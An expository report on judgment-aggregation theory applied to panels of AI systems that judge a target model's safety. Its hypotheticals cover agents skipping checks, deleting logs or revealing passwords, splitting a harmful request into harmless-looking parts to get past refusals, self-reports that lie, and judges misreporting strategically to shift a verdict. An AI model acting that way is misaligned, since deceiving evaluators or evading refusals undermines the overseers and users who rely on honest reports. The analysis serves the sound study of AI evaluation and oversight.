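Dietrich's theorem concerns *implication agendas*, which contain simple claims, such as a and b, and conditionals that connect them. Each side of a conditional can be a simple claim or several joined by "and", and the conditional can run one way ("if") or both ways ("if and only if"). No conditional can be trivially true, and every simple claim in a conditional must also be on the agenda. On the subjunctive reading, the quota rule that accepts a claim or conditional only if all the judges do is consistent for every implication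 agenda. It is the only consistent quota rule that uses the same threshold for every claim and conditional.

Other quotas also often work. Suppose ten judges vote on whether a monitor will crash, whether an agent will skip its checks and whether it will publish a faulty update. They also vote on two conditionals, that the agent would skip its checks if the monitor crashed and that it would publish a faulty update if it skipped them. The panel can require eight votes for each conditional, eight for the crash, six for the skipped checks and four for the faulty update (numbers from one of Dietrich's examples). The thresholds for the simple claims can never rise along a chain. If the chain closes into a loop, the simple claims in it need equal thresholds, and the conditionals between them need unanimity.

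The chain also contains a minimal inconsistent set of four claims: the crash, both conditionals and no faulty update. The panel need not check this set separately, because it must also accept or reject the claim that checks were skipped, and either answer creates a smaller inconsistent set. Accepting the claim is inconsistent with one conditional and no faulty update, while rejecting it is inconsistent with the other conditional and the crash. Dietrich generalises this shortcut, which greatly reduces the number of sets to check on large agendas.

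On the material reading, a chain of conditionals has no consistent quotas, because the claim in the middle would need a threshold of 1 as the "then" part of one conditional and a threshold of n as the "if" part of the next. Agendas of simple claims joined in pairs by "if and only if" have no consistent quotas either.

Even on the subjunctive reading, there may be little choice of quota rule. For a court that votes on contract, breach, liability and the legal rule, Dietrich's conditions leave only the quota rule that requires unanimity for all four. Conditionals with the same "if" part can restrict the choice just as much. One example is the claim "if an operator gave the order, the agent would delete its log", together with the same claim about its backups and the same claim about both. These three claims are linked in the same way as contract, breach and liability, and all three need unanimity.

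Dietrich warns that the possibility may disappear if the conditionals can contain "or". The result also doesn't cover agendas where the judges must respect a further constraint, such as that an agent can respond to a prompt in only one way.

### Three responses to one prompt

Suppose a user asks an AI system for help with a task that may be harmful. The system can comply, refuse or ask what the help is for, and each run ends in exactly one of these responses. The panel judges three claims about what the system would do if it received this prompt: that it would comply, that it would refuse, and that it would ask. The analysis of this agenda is an original application of the definitions, not a published theorem.

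At most one of the claims can be true, because the system can't give two of the responses in the same run. Whether at least one must be true depends on *conditional excluded middle*, the principle that either b would be true if a were true, or b would be false if a were true. Stalnaker accepts this principle and Lewis rejects it.

If Stalnaker is right, exactly one of the three claims is true. Either the system would comply or it would not comply, and if it would not comply, the same principle implies that it would refuse or that it would ask. There are only three rational judgment sets, one for each response, and the agenda is strongly connected:

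| Starting claim | Helper | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Would comply | none | would not refuse |
| Would not refuse | would not comply | would ask |
| Would ask | none | would not comply |
| Would not comply | would not ask | would refuse |
| Would refuse | none | would not ask |
| Would not ask | would not refuse | would comply |

Here "would not" means the denial of the "would" claim, which is equivalent on Stalnaker's view. The rows form a loop through all six claims, so the chain condition holds. The claims "would comply" and "would refuse" form a minimal inconsistent set, and negating both makes the set consistent, since the system may be one that would ask. Therefore, only dictatorships satisfy unanimity and independence. Majority voting fails when three judges each name a different response, because two of the three judges reject each response.

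The panel can easily avoid this dictatorship by using plurality voting, which picks the response that the most judges name and settles ties by some fixed order. The result is always rational and respects unanimity, and no judge is a dictator. The only condition it violates is independence. Suppose three of seven judges say the system would comply. If the other four all say it would refuse, the panel concludes that it would refuse. If two of them say it would refuse and two say it would ask, the panel concludes that it would comply, even though the same three judges accept that claim in both cases.

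That seems a small loss when each judge is in effect answering one question with three options. But it lets whoever writes the options influence the result, since dividing refusals into "refuses with a reason" and "refuses without one" could split the four votes and reverse the outcome. With only two options the problem disappears, because "would refuse" then means "would not comply", and an odd-numbered panel can decide by majority.

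### If none of the three need be true

If Lewis is right, all three claims may be false. The system would give one of the responses, but there may be no particular response that it would give. A fourth judgment set, which rejects all three claims, is then rational. Apart from a claim and its negation, the only minimal inconsistent sets are the pairs of "would" claims. All of these sets have two members, so an odd-numbered panel that votes by majority never contradicts itself.

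A consistent report can still be inaccurate. When three judges each name a different response, the majority rejects all three claims, so the panel describes a system whose response is not settled, which none of the judges believes. A developer would read the same report if all three judges had agreed that the response varies.

Adding "might" claims makes the report more informative. Lewis holds that the system might comply exactly when it is not true that it would do something other than comply. Each judge then lists the responses the system might give, and a "would" claim is true if its response is the only one on the list. Majority voting no longer works, because if three judges each list a different single response, a majority rejects every "might" claim. But the panel can merge the lists, accepting "might comply" if at least one judge does and "would comply" only if all do. Its answers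 are consistent because they describe the merged list. When the judges disagree as before, the panel reports that the system might comply, might refuse and might ask.

### The case for each logic

Lewis's best-known example, borrowed from Quine, concerns the French composer Bizet and the Italian composer Verdi. One claim is that if they had been compatriots, Bizet would have been Italian, and the other is that Verdi would have been French. Neither seems true, because neither situation is closer to the actual one than the other. Stalnaker replies that closeness is vague. Each way of making it precise makes one of the two claims true, so it is definite that one of them is true but indefinite which.

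Everyday language tends to favour Stalnaker. Someone who hears "it's not the case that you would live if you ate this mushroom" will conclude that you would die if you ate it. "No one would decline if they were invited" also seems to mean "each person would not decline if they were invited". *Talking about worlds* notes that even Lewis conceded it sounds contradictory to deny both that Bizet would be Italian if he and Verdi were compatriots and that he would not be.

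An argument from probability supports the same conclusion. Most people say it is 50 percent likely that an unflipped fair coin would have landed heads if flipped, and 50 percent likely that it would have landed tails. These two claims can't both be true, so the probability that one of them is true is 100 percent. This is hard to explain unless one of them must be true.

Chance also provides an argument against Stalnaker. Lin (2024) presents it in *The Logic of Counterfactuals and the Epistemology of Causal Inference*, using a treatment that would have some chance of curing a patient and some chance of failing. The same argument applies to a system that would comply in 50 percent of runs, refuse in 30 percent and ask in 20 percent. If the system received the prompt, it would have some chance of refusing, so it could refuse. If it is also true that it would comply, then it would comply and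 could refuse, which seems absurd. So it is false that it would comply, and by the same reasoning it is false that it would refuse and false that it would ask.

Stalnaker thinks that saying a system "might refuse" usually means that, for all we know, it would refuse. On that reading, the claim expresses our ignorance and can be true even if the system would in fact comply.

Lin also considers an argument for Stalnaker's view from scientific practice. The Rubin causal model, a framework for estimating the effects of treatments that underpinned the 2021 Nobel Prize in Economics, assumes that each patient either would recover with the treatment or would not. Lin proves that a central result of the framework holds without this assumption, so the framework may not support Stalnaker as strongly as it seems to.

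### Systems that answer at random

Language models usually choose their words by a random draw, so the 50-30-20 system is a realistic case. Lewis's logic seems to fit yes-or-no judgments about it better than Stalnaker's. Under Lewis's logic, a judge who knows the percentages can reject all three claims, which lets the developer know that no response is assured. Under Stalnaker's, the judge would have to accept one, presumably "would comply", and would then give the same answer as a judge who thinks the system always complies. The encyclopedia attributes to Kocurek the view that such claims are neither settled as true nor settled as false. That may describe the system well, but a judge who must accept or reject every claim can't express it.

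The choice of logic matters less if the random draw is fixed. A program can store and reuse its random seed, the number that starts its random process. If everything else is the same, the prompt and seed together determine the response, so exactly one "would" claim about that pair is true on either logic. The same holds for predictions of what the system *will* do in an upcoming run. In both cases, the only rules that satisfy independence are again dictatorships, so the panel needs plurality voting or something similar.

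Lewis's logic has its own difficulty with random systems. The philosopher Alan Hájek holds that the claim "b would be true" is correct only if b's chance would be 100 percent, and he concludes that most ordinary "would" claims are false. By that standard, if a model has even a tiny chance of giving each response, all three claims are false for every prompt, and the panel's report contains nothing useful.

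A developer can avoid this by saying what share of runs "would" requires. The links between the three claims then depend on the share:

| "Would" means | How many of the three claims can be true | A rule that works |
|---|---|---|
| In at least 90 percent of runs | none or one | majority voting by an odd-numbered panel |
| In at least 40 percent of runs | none, one or two | accept a claim if more than two-thirds of the judges do |
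| In at least 20 percent of runs | one, two or three | accept a claim if any judge does |

The first row applies to any required share above one half, the second to shares above one third and up to one half, and the third to shares above zero and up to one third. No share forces a dictatorship. At least one claim is guaranteed to be true only if the required share is one third or less, and in that case all three can be true together. These results are also original.

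With a share of 90 percent, the claims have the same links as on Lewis's view, but a few exceptional runs no longer make a "would" claim false. However, the judges have to estimate how often the system gives each response, and only experiments can show how well they do that. Lewis and Stalnaker also both accept the principle that if a system would do one thing and would do another, it would do both. This principle fails on the 90 percent reading, so a developer who cares about a combination of behaviours has to ask about it directly.

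## Systems that judge themselves and each other

So far, every member of the panel has judged the same AI system. A developer may instead ask each system about itself. Suppose three systems must keep a password secret, and the developer asks each, "Could you reveal the password to a user?" System A answers yes, and Systems B and C answer no.

These answers don't conflict. "I could reveal it" is a claim about whichever system says it, so the three systems answered different questions. The developer can simply list the answers side by side. Two of the three systems said no, but that isn't a majority verdict on a single claim, and it gives no reason to doubt what A said about itself.

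The word "I" may need clarifying, though. If the three systems are copies of one model with the same instructions and tools, each answer may be about what that model could do. The answers then conflict on a single claim, so at least one is wrong.

The developer needs an aggregation rule when the systems judge a common target, as in the earlier examples, or when they judge one another. The developer may also need one when a known fact links claims about different systems, because the systems' self-reports, taken together, can then contradict that fact.

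### Who is a J?

In *On the Question "Who Is a J?"*, Kasher and Rubinstein (1997) study groups whose members judge which of them have some property, called being a J. Their examples include who counts as a Jew under Israel's Law of Return and who counts as a Sikh if Sikhs are to guard certain temples. Each member lists the members it considers to be Js, and a rule turns these lists into one list for the group. If the members are three AI systems and J means "could reveal the password", each system judges itself and the other two, so there are nine judgments, three of them self-judgments.

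Kasher and Rubinstein show that only dictatorships satisfy unanimity and independence when everyone agrees that at least one member is a J and at least one isn't, and the group's list must respect this too. Saporiti (2011), in *A Proof for 'Who is a J' Impossibility Theorem*, proves this directly for groups of three or more, with the example of countries judging which of them are democracies.

List's theorem on possible worlds is a variant of this one, so the result doesn't depend on the judges judging themselves. As Mongin stresses, this theorem too depends on the constraint that some members are Js and some aren't.

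A developer might also ask which systems would behave alike, for instance by giving the same answer to every prompt. If A would behave like B, and B like C, then A would behave like C. Kasher and Rubinstein give an example in which majority judgments violate this condition. One judge thinks all three are alike, another thinks only A and B are, and the third thinks only B and C are. Majorities hold that A is like B and B is like C, but not that A is like C. For such questions, only oligarchic rules satisfy unanimity and independence, so any oligarch can prevent the group from treating two systems as alike.

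### Letting each member decide about itself

Under *self-determination*, a member is on the group's list exactly when it puts itself there. Kasher and Rubinstein call this the liberal rule, and they show that it is the only rule that meets five conditions when members may submit any list at all. Sung and Dimitrov (2005), in *On the Axiomatic Characterization of "Who Is a J?"*, found that three of the five are enough:

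- *Symmetry*: if two members hold matching positions in the judgments, the group puts both on its list or neither.
- *A weaker form of independence*: the verdict on a member depends only on the judgments about that member and on which other members are on the group's list.
- *The liberal principle*: if any member considers itself a J, the group's list isn't empty, and if any member considers itself a non-J, the list doesn't include everyone.

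The other two conditions, unanimity and monotonicity, follow from these three.

Kasher and Rubinstein don't take their theorem as a reason to adopt self-determination, just as Arrow's theorem isn't a reason to adopt dictatorship. Someone who dislikes the rule can use the theorem to find a condition to reject. For AI systems, the obvious candidate is the liberal principle. Under this principle, if one system wrongly believes it has access to the password, the panel can't conclude that no system could reveal it. Kasher and Rubinstein also suggest that fairness may require self-determination for political groups but not for professional ones. A system's ability to reveal a password seems closer to a professional qualification, because the system can be wrong about it.

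Self-determination can avoid the contradiction in the contract case. Suppose the systems judge which of them always ask permission, which always keep a log, and which always do both. Under majority voting, the group can accept that a system does each but reject that it does both. Under self-determination, all the verdicts on a system come from that system, so they are consistent if its own answers are. Miller's *Separation of Decisions in Group Identification* shows that self-determination is the only non-trivial rule that treats the members alike and always gives the same list whether the group judges a compound property as a whole or in parts.

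### An anonymised test

Suppose a tester sends all three systems the same trick prompt, removes the names from the results, and reports only that at least one system revealed the password. Assume that each system's random draws are fixed, so that a system that revealed the password would do so again if it received the prompt. The systems now judge which of them would reveal it, and each says "not me". None of them contradicts the test, because each blames another system:

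| | Would A reveal it? | Would B reveal it? | Would C reveal it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| System A | no | yes | no |
| System B | no | no | yes |
| System C | no | yes | no |
| Self-determination | no | no | no |
| Majority | no | yes | no |

Under self-determination, each system's self-report decides its own case, so all three systems are cleared, which contradicts the test. The developer can infer that at least one self-report is false, but not which one. Under majority voting, B is blamed, which is consistent with the test.

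Majority voting can also contradict the test. If C blames A instead of B, the blame goes in a circle and each system has only one accuser, so the majority clears all three. There are 27 ways for all three systems to deny that they would reveal the password while blaming one or both of the others. Self-determination contradicts the test in all 27, and majority voting does so only in the two where the blame goes in a circle. (These counts and the other calculations about this test are original to this report.) But a verdict consistent with the test may still be false, and under majority voting any two systems can shift the blame to the third.

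The any-one rule here blames every system that at least one judge blames. Its result is always consistent with the test. It blames B and C in the table, and all three systems if each blames the next in a circle. If the tester also reports that at least one system kept the password secret, blaming all three contradicts the report, and Kasher and Rubinstein's theorem applies.

### Between self-determination and majority rule

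Samet and Schmeidler (2003), in *Between liberalism and democracy*, study *consent rules*, which give a member's view of itself some extra weight without always making it decisive. In a 1998 version of the paper, they compare this to standing for political office, where a candidate usually needs some supporters but not a majority. A consent rule has two quotas, s and t, which Yang and Dimitrov (2016), in *How Hard Is It to Control a Group?*, define as follows:

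- If a member says yes about itself, the group accepts this when at least s members, including that member, say yes about it. Otherwise the group says no.
- If a member says no about itself, the group accepts this when at least t members, including that member, say no about it. Otherwise the group says yes.

If both quotas are 1, the rule is self-determination. If the group has n members, with n odd, and both quotas are (n + 1)/2, the rule is majority voting. In the table above, the group clears all three systems if t is 1, blames B if t is 2, and blames B and C if t is 3.

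Samet and Schmeidler require that the two quotas, s and t, sum to at most n + 2, where n is the number of systems, so that extra support for a claim never counts against it. With three systems the limit is 5, so setting both quotas at 3 breaks the rule. Suppose System A judges that it would not reveal the password, B judges that A would, and C agrees with A. A's answer has only two of the three supporters it needs, so the group concludes that A would reveal the password. If A then changes its answer to agree with B, the new answer also has only two supporters, so the group concludes that A would not reveal it.

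The 1998 version considers only rules with equal quotas. It shows that these are the only rules that satisfy independence, monotonicity, symmetry and *duality*, the condition that if all the judges reverse all their answers, the group does too. Given independence, duality is equivalent to the positive-negative neutrality in Nagai and Ono's theorem. Symmetry means that the result stays the same if members swap names both as judges and as systems being judged. Anonymity is stronger because it requires the result to stay the same even if members swap only as judges, so a system's view of itself gets no special weight. Among these rules, only majority voting in odd-numbered groups satisfies anonymity.

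For dangerous behaviour, a developer may prefer unequal quotas. If s is 1 and t is higher, the panel accepts any system's statement that it would reveal the password, but accepts a denial only if others support it. This makes sense if systems seldom report faults they don't have. When s is 1 and t is n, the consent rule is the same as the any-one rule.

No other consent rule satisfies unanimity and always respects the test result. If each system blames only itself, the group blames nobody unless s is 1. If each system blames only the next one in a circle, each denial has n − 1 supporters, so the group blames nobody unless t is at least n.

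The choice of panel members can also affect the verdict. Yang and Dimitrov study an outsider who tries to get certain members onto the group's list by adding or removing other members while the quotas stay the same. Suppose the panel is listing the systems that would keep the password secret, and a system needs one supporter besides itself to be listed. Its supplier could keep adding systems to the panel until one of them supported it. This never works under self-determination, because only a system's own opinion determines whether it is listed.

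### When two systems have the last word

Self-determination gives every system authority over the claim about itself. Giving such authority to only two systems can already conflict with unanimity. Suppose that A and B have the last word on themselves, C has no such right, and the three systems respond to the anonymised test like this:

| | Would A reveal it? | Would B reveal it? | Would C reveal it? |
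|---|---|---|---|
| System A | no | yes | no |
| System B | yes | no | no |
| System C | yes | no | no |

The panel must clear A and B because each clears itself, and C because all three clear it. But the test showed that at least one of the three systems would reveal the password.

Dietrich and List (2004), in *A Liberal Paradox for Judgment Aggregation*, a paper that appeared in a journal in 2008, show that this problem is common. Their result generalises a 1970 theorem by the economist Amartya Sen, in which individual rights over parts of a ranking conflict with unanimous preferences. It applies to *connected* agendas. An agenda is connected if, for any two of its claims, we can do the following:

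- take each claim or its negation, and
- add other claims from the agenda that are consistent with either of the two chosen claims alone but not with both together.

In the example, the chosen claims are "A would not reveal it" and "B would not reveal it", and the added claim is "C would not reveal it".

On a connected agenda, no rule that always gives consistent results can respect unanimity and also let two judges each decide at least one claim. On any other agenda, some rule can. The proof works like the example. One judge with authority accepts the first chosen claim and the added claims, the other accepts the second chosen claim and the added claims, and everyone else agrees with one of them. The group must then accept all of these claims, which are inconsistent together.

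The court's agenda is connected but not strongly connected, and it doesn't force a dictatorship. The theorem doesn't assume independence, so a panel can't avoid its result by letting the verdict on one claim depend on the judges' answers about others.

Dietrich and List prove the same result for groups of experts. In their example, half of a committee are experts on whether carbon dioxide emissions exceed a threshold, and the other half are experts on whether exceeding it would lead to global warming. Each half answers yes to its own question and no to the other half's. If the committee follows its experts on both questions, it must conclude that there will be global warming, which every member denies.

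The panel can avoid inconsistency if at least one judge defers, meaning that it accepts what the others say about the claims under their authority. Everything the panel has to accept is then in that judge's own judgment set, which must be consistent. In the password example, C could defer by accepting A's and B's denials. But C would then have to conclude that C itself would reveal the password, so the blame would fall on the system that trusted the others.

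Authority also causes no conflict if the claims under different judges' authority are unconnected, even when combined with other claims on the agenda. This happens when systems report only on themselves and no known fact connects their reports. Otherwise the panel must limit either the judges' authority or the unanimity rule. Dietrich and List think that for questions of fact, the choice depends on which rule is better at finding the truth.

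### Does a system know itself best?

The main argument for giving a system authority over claims about itself is that it may have *privileged access*, a way of knowing one's own mental states that differs from how others know them. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) gives the example of knowing whether you are hungry without observing your own behaviour. If an AI system has similar access to its internal states, its self-reports may contain information that other judges lack. According to *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025), such a system should be able to report its own state better than another system with the same external information could.

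Knowing what one would do is harder than knowing one's present state. People who know they are hungry may not know whether they would steal food if they were starving. Even a system that knows what it would do may have a reason to lie about it.

How much authority a system should have therefore depends on how often its self-reports are right compared with other systems' judgments. Suppose that five systems judge whether one of them would reveal the password, and that both answers are equally likely beforehand. If the other four are each right 60 percent of the time, all the errors are independent, and both kinds of error are equally bad, the best consent rule is as follows:

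| How often the system is right about itself | Best rule |
|---|---|
| 50 to 69 percent | majority voting |
| 69 to 84 percent | accept its answer if at least one other system agrees |
| More than 84 percent | self-determination |

These limits are original calculations that compare the odds that the system is right with the combined odds that the systems disagreeing with it are right. For example, if four judges are each right 60 percent of the time, an answer they all agree on is as reliable as one from a single judge who is right about 84 percent of the time. If the four tend to make the same mistakes, their agreement is weaker evidence, and the system's own answer deserves more weight.

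The argument from privileged access therefore needs evidence that systems predict their own behaviour better than others do. But *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) found that a model's answers about itself predicted its behaviour no better than other models' answers about themselves did.

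## Five rules applied to the same three reports

A developer who gives up one of the theorem's conditions can choose among several rules, and these can give opposite reports on the same answers. Suppose three AI systems judge how a target system handles one dangerous request. Each says whether the target always refuses when a user makes the request directly (p), whether it always refuses when a user splits the request into harmless-looking parts (q), and whether it always refuses in both cases ("both").

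| | p: direct | q: split | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| System A | yes | yes | yes |
| System B | yes | no | no |
| System C | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

This is the pattern of the contract case, so the majority contradicts itself. Five rules avoid the contradiction in different ways:

| Rule | p | q | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vote on p and q, then derive "both" | yes | yes | yes |
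| Require unanimity for each yes | no | no | no |
| Vote on the claims in sequence | depends on the order | depends on the order | depends on the order |
| Minimise disagreement with the judges | tie | tie | tie |
| Average the answers as probabilities | 67 percent | 67 percent | 33 percent |

Except where a source is named, the calculations for this example are original.

### Voting on the premises

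A *premise-based rule* takes majority votes on some claims, the premises, and derives the remaining verdicts from the results. If p and q are the premises, each gets two of the three votes, so the panel accepts p and q and must also accept "both". The panel therefore clears the target, although two of the three judges think some form of the request gets through.

The rule gives up independence, because the verdict on "both" depends on the votes on p and q. In a safety report, it can give false reassurance, and the risk grows with the number of premises. Suppose there are three ways to phrase the request, and each judge finds that a different one gets the target to comply. For each phrasing, two of the three judges then say "always refuses", so the panel concludes that the target refuses all three, although every judge thinks it complies with one. Pettit's employees ended up in the same way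 with a sacrifice that none of them supported.

The result also depends on which claims serve as premises. The developer could ask about p and about whether splitting the request makes a difference. System A judges that it makes no difference, while B and C judge that it does. Majorities then hold that the target always refuses direct requests and that splitting makes a difference. Together, these imply that split requests sometimes succeed. The report is now yes-no-no, although the systems' judgments are the same as before.

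Dietrich and List (2026), in *Collective intelligence through aggregation*, see no problem with this if it is clear which variables are basic and which derive from them. They warn that there may be no clear way to tell in a complex system such as the economy or the climate. For the target, p and q look more basic than "both", but a tester who studies the effect of splitting could reasonably disagree.

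### Requiring unanimity

Under the court's cautious rule, the panel accepts a claim only if all the judges do. No claim here has three supporters, so the panel's report is no-no-no, which is consistent for the same reason as in the court's case. The rule satisfies independence but violates positive-negative neutrality, since one "no" outweighs two "yes" answers.

Its typical error is a false alarm. The report describes a target that fails in both ways, which none of the judges believes, and the developer may waste time on a defence that already works. To compare this with the premise-based rule, suppose that each judge misses a real weakness 30 percent of the time and reports a nonexistent one 5 percent of the time, with independent errors for p and q:

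| Rule | Clears a target that fails only on split requests | Fails to clear a sound target |
|---|---|---|
| Premise-based | 21 percent | 1.4 percent |
| Unanimity | 2 percent | 26 percent |

A developer could hardly use a rule that fails a quarter of all sound targets without some cheap way to check the alarms.

### Voting in sequence

List treats the premise-based rule as a special case of *sequential* rules. The panel takes the claims one at a time and adopts the majority's verdict on each, unless that verdict conflicts with earlier ones. If it does, the earlier verdicts settle the matter. The three claims have six possible orders:

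| Order | Report | Same as |
|---|---|---|
| p, q, both; or q, p, both | yes-yes-yes | System A |
| p, both, q; or both, p, q | yes-no-no | System B |
| q, both, p; or both, q, p | no-yes-no | System C |

In every order, the majority decides the first two claims and the third follows logically from them. The order therefore determines whether the panel clears the target, blames split requests or blames direct ones, and the developer may repair the wrong defence as a result. Putting "both" first at least prevents the panel from clearing a target that most judges would not clear.

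The order matters only in the six combinations of answers, out of 64, in which the majority's verdicts contradict each other. In the other 58, every order gives the majority's verdicts. But List (2004) shows that this dependence on order leaves decisions open to strategic voting and to strategic choices by whoever sets the agenda. In the example, whoever writes the questionnaire can get any of the three reports from the same answers by changing the order.

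Nagai and Ono apply a sequential majority procedure, due to Peleg and Zamir, to the agendas in their theorem. Their covering test is a quick way to check whether a verdict conflicts with earlier ones. In the earlier example about an agent's log, the majority thought the log was sure to be on at steps 2 and 4 but not at steps 1 and 3. If the panel votes on the steps from first to last, it gets System C's answers. If it votes from last to first, it gets System B's, and if it starts with steps 2 and 4, it gets System A's.

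Premise-based and sequential rules give up only part of independence. *Aggregation theory and the relevance of some issues to others* (Dietrich 2015) replaces independence with a weaker condition, under which the verdict on a claim may depend on the judges' answers about any claim *relevant* to it. Under the premise-based rule, p and q are relevant to "both" but not to each other. Under a sequential rule, earlier claims are relevant to later ones. The weaker condition allows rules with any order of priority among the claims, but Dietrich also proves four new impossibility theorems for it, so weakening independence doesn't always help.

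### Minimising disagreement

A *distance-based rule* chooses the rational judgment set that disagrees least with the judges' answers. The simplest measure, the Hamming distance, counts the claims on which two judgment sets differ. The panel adds up the distances to all the judges:

| Possible report | From A | From B | From C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes-yes-yes | 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| yes-no-no | 2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
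| no-yes-no | 2 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| no-no-no | 3 | 1 | 1 | 5 |

The majority's own answers would have a total of only 3, but they are contradictory. Three consistent reports tie, so the panel needs a way to choose between them. Always choosing System A's report would favour one judge, and always choosing yes-no-no would favour some claims over others. The developer could instead rule out yes-yes-yes, the only report that clears the target, and publish the other two. In both, some form of the request gets through, but the form differs.

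Ties are less of a problem with more judges, but the result can be worse. Suppose three of seven judges answer like System A, two like B and two like C. The totals are then 8, 10, 10 and 13, and the panel clears the target although four of the seven deny "both". The majorities for p and for q are five to two, while the majority against "both" is only four to three, and the rule overturns the narrowest majority even if it is the one the developer cares about most.

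Like the premise-based and sequential rules, the distance-based rule violates independence. Repeating a question can also change its result. If the questionnaire includes "both" twice in different words, the three-judge totals become 6, 5, 5 and 6, and yes-yes-yes drops out of the tie. A developer could get the same effect openly by giving "both" double weight.

### Averaging degrees of belief

Dietrich and List (2023), in *The impossibility of non-manipulable probability aggregation*, use the same pattern of answers to show what changes when the answers are probabilities. If "yes" is a probability of 1 and "no" a probability of 0, the averages are 2/3, 2/3 and 1/3. These don't conflict, because two claims can each be 67 percent likely when the chance that both are true is only 33 percent.

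Real judges are seldom certain, though. The degrees of belief below would give the same yes-or-no answers if each system said yes to anything it thought more than 50 percent likely. The first four columns show how each system divides 100 percent among the four possibilities.

| | Refuses both | Refuses only direct | Refuses only split | Refuses neither | p | q |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 85 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 90 | 90 |
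| System B | 20 | 60 | 10 | 10 | 80 | 30 |
| System C | 30 | 10 | 30 | 30 | 40 | 60 |
| Average | 45 | 25 | 15 | 15 | 70 | 60 |

Here "refuses" means "always refuses". The probability of p is the sum of the first two columns, and the probability of q is the sum of the first and third. Each judge's four numbers are non-negative and add up to 100, so the averages across judges are also non-negative and add up to 100. The averages are therefore a coherent set of beliefs, and the same argument works for any weights that add up to 1.

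Each judge has a weight of one third, so no judge dictates the result. When the group can answer only yes (1) or no (0), it can't adopt the average of the two, so one judge must have all the weight. *Probabilistic opinion pooling generalized. Part one* (Dietrich and List, 2017) uses this point to explain why similar conditions lead to averaging for probabilities and to dictatorship for yes-or-no answers.

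Their theorem for agendas like this one has two conditions, independence (now applied to probabilities) and a strong form of unanimity. The second condition covers any finite list of pairs of claims, such as "q, given not p". If each judge's probabilities are consistent with certainty about the first claim in every pair given the second, the group's probabilities must be too. The theorem applies if the agenda has a minimal inconsistent set of three or more claims, and more than four claims that are neither necessary nor impossible. The example has six such claims, counting negations. The only rules that meet both conditions are *linear*, meaning that the group's probability for each claim is a weighted average of the judges' probabilities, with the same weights for every claim.

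Ordinary unanimity requires only that the group be certain of whatever all the judges are certain of. This is too weak here, because it allows the panel to take the lowest probability that any judge gives to p, to q and to "both", which in the table are 40, 30 and 20 percent. The results are always coherent. Coherence requires only that the probability of "both" be no higher than that of p or that of q, and no lower than their sum minus 100 percent. If each judge's probabilities meet these requirements, the lowest ones do too.

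But suppose one judge is certain that the target always refuses direct requests but doesn't always refuse split ones, and another judge is certain of the reverse. Both are certain that it always refuses at least one form, yet the lowest-value rule gives p and q each a probability of 0. The stronger condition excludes this. If the panel assigns probabilities to every combination of claims that "and", "or" and "not" can express, ordinary unanimity is enough to single out averaging. This was proved in the early 1980s by Aczél and Wagner and by McConway.

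The drawback of averaging is that it doesn't produce a yes-or-no report. If the developer converts the averages of 70, 60 and 45 percent back into answers, counting anything above 50 percent as "yes", the result is yes-yes-no, and the answers contradict each other again.

Averaging can also give decisive evidence too little weight. Suppose System B has seen the target comply with a split request and lowers its probability for q from 30 percent to 0. The average falls only from 60 to 50 percent, even though one reliable observation is enough to settle q. An average of 50 percent also doesn't show whether all the judges are unsure or half are certain that q is true and half are certain that it is false.

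Averaging can also create or change connections between claims. If one judge gives p and q 90 percent each, another gives them 10 percent each, and both treat the claims as independent, the first judge gives "p and q" 81 percent and the second gives it 1 percent. The averages are 50 percent for p, 50 percent for q and 41 percent for both. Independence would give only 25 percent for both, so the averages imply a strong link between the two defences, although neither judge believes there is one.

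When later evidence arrives, the order of updating and averaging can also affect the result. Suppose further tests establish p. If the judges update their beliefs and the panel then averages them, q has a probability of 64.8 percent. If the panel instead updates the old averages, the probability is 64.3 percent. *Consensus in Motion* (Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues, 2025) proves that the two methods agree if the judges gave the new information the same probability beforehand. Here they gave p 90, 80 and 40 percent. The gap is small in this case, but a developer should choose the method before the tests.

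### When the judges form a line

The panel may not need any of these rules if the judges differ in a simple way. Suppose System C now answers no-no-no:

| | p | q | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| System A (most trusting) | yes | yes | yes |
| System B | yes | no | no |
| System C (least trusting) | no | no | no |
| Majority | yes | no | no |

On every claim, A is at least as trusting as B, and B is at least as trusting as C. Any majority must therefore include B, so the majority's answers match B's and are consistent because B's are. In the original example, A is the most trusting, but B trusts the target more than C does with direct requests and less with split ones.

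In 46 of the 64 possible combinations of answers, the judges can be ordered from most to least trusting. List describes a looser condition, *unidimensional alignment*, under which the judges can be ordered so that each claim's supporters are all at one end and its opponents all at the other, though the supporters' end may differ from claim to claim. For example, judges who answer yes-no-no, no-no-no and no-yes-no meet the condition in that order, and the majority again agrees with the middle judge. This condition covers all 58 combinations in which the majority is consistent.

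An even simpler check uses pairs of claims. The majority can contradict itself by accepting p, q and "not both" only if, for each pair of these claims, some judge accepts the two together. Systems A, B and C each accept a different pair.

AI judges might form a line if they had the same evidence and differed only in how much of it they needed before trusting a target. They are less likely to if one has mostly tried direct requests and another has mostly tried split requests, although that variety is a good reason to have a panel. Dietrich and List extend the idea to numerical answers. If the judges can be placed in a single order that runs from highest to lowest answer on every question, the median answers all come from one judge and are therefore consistent.

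### Answering strategically

In the court example, a judge could block a verdict of liability by lying about the contract. System B can do something similar under the premise-based rule. B thinks "both" is false, but the panel is about to accept it. If B falsely denies p, only A supports p, and the panel rejects "both". The report is then no-yes-no, which matches what B believes about "both" but contradicts what it believes about each form of the request.

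The distance-based rule has the same weakness. If the panel breaks ties in favour of yes-yes-yes, C can misreport its judgments to match B's, and the panel will choose yes-no-no. Under averaging, a judge only needs to exaggerate. System B's true estimate for q is 30 percent, and by reporting 0 it moves the average from 60 to 50 percent, closer to that estimate.

Dietrich and List call a rule *manipulable* if a judge can ever move the group's answer to some question towards the judge's own sincere answer by misreporting its views on that question or on others. The definition requires the possible answers to have an order, as "no" and "yes" or numbers do.

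Three of their theorems show how hard it is to rule out manipulation. The theorems concern *non-simple* problems. An assignment of answers to some of the questions is minimal inconsistent if it can't be extended to a consistent set of answers to all the questions, but can be once any one of its answers is dropped. A problem is non-simple if some minimal inconsistent assignment covers more than two questions. "Yes to p, yes to q, no to both" is such an assignment. "p is 80 percent likely, q is 60 percent likely and both are 30 percent likely" is another, because the first two probabilities require at least 40 percent for "both". These are the median answers in the table of beliefs, so taking the median on each question gives inconsistent answers there.

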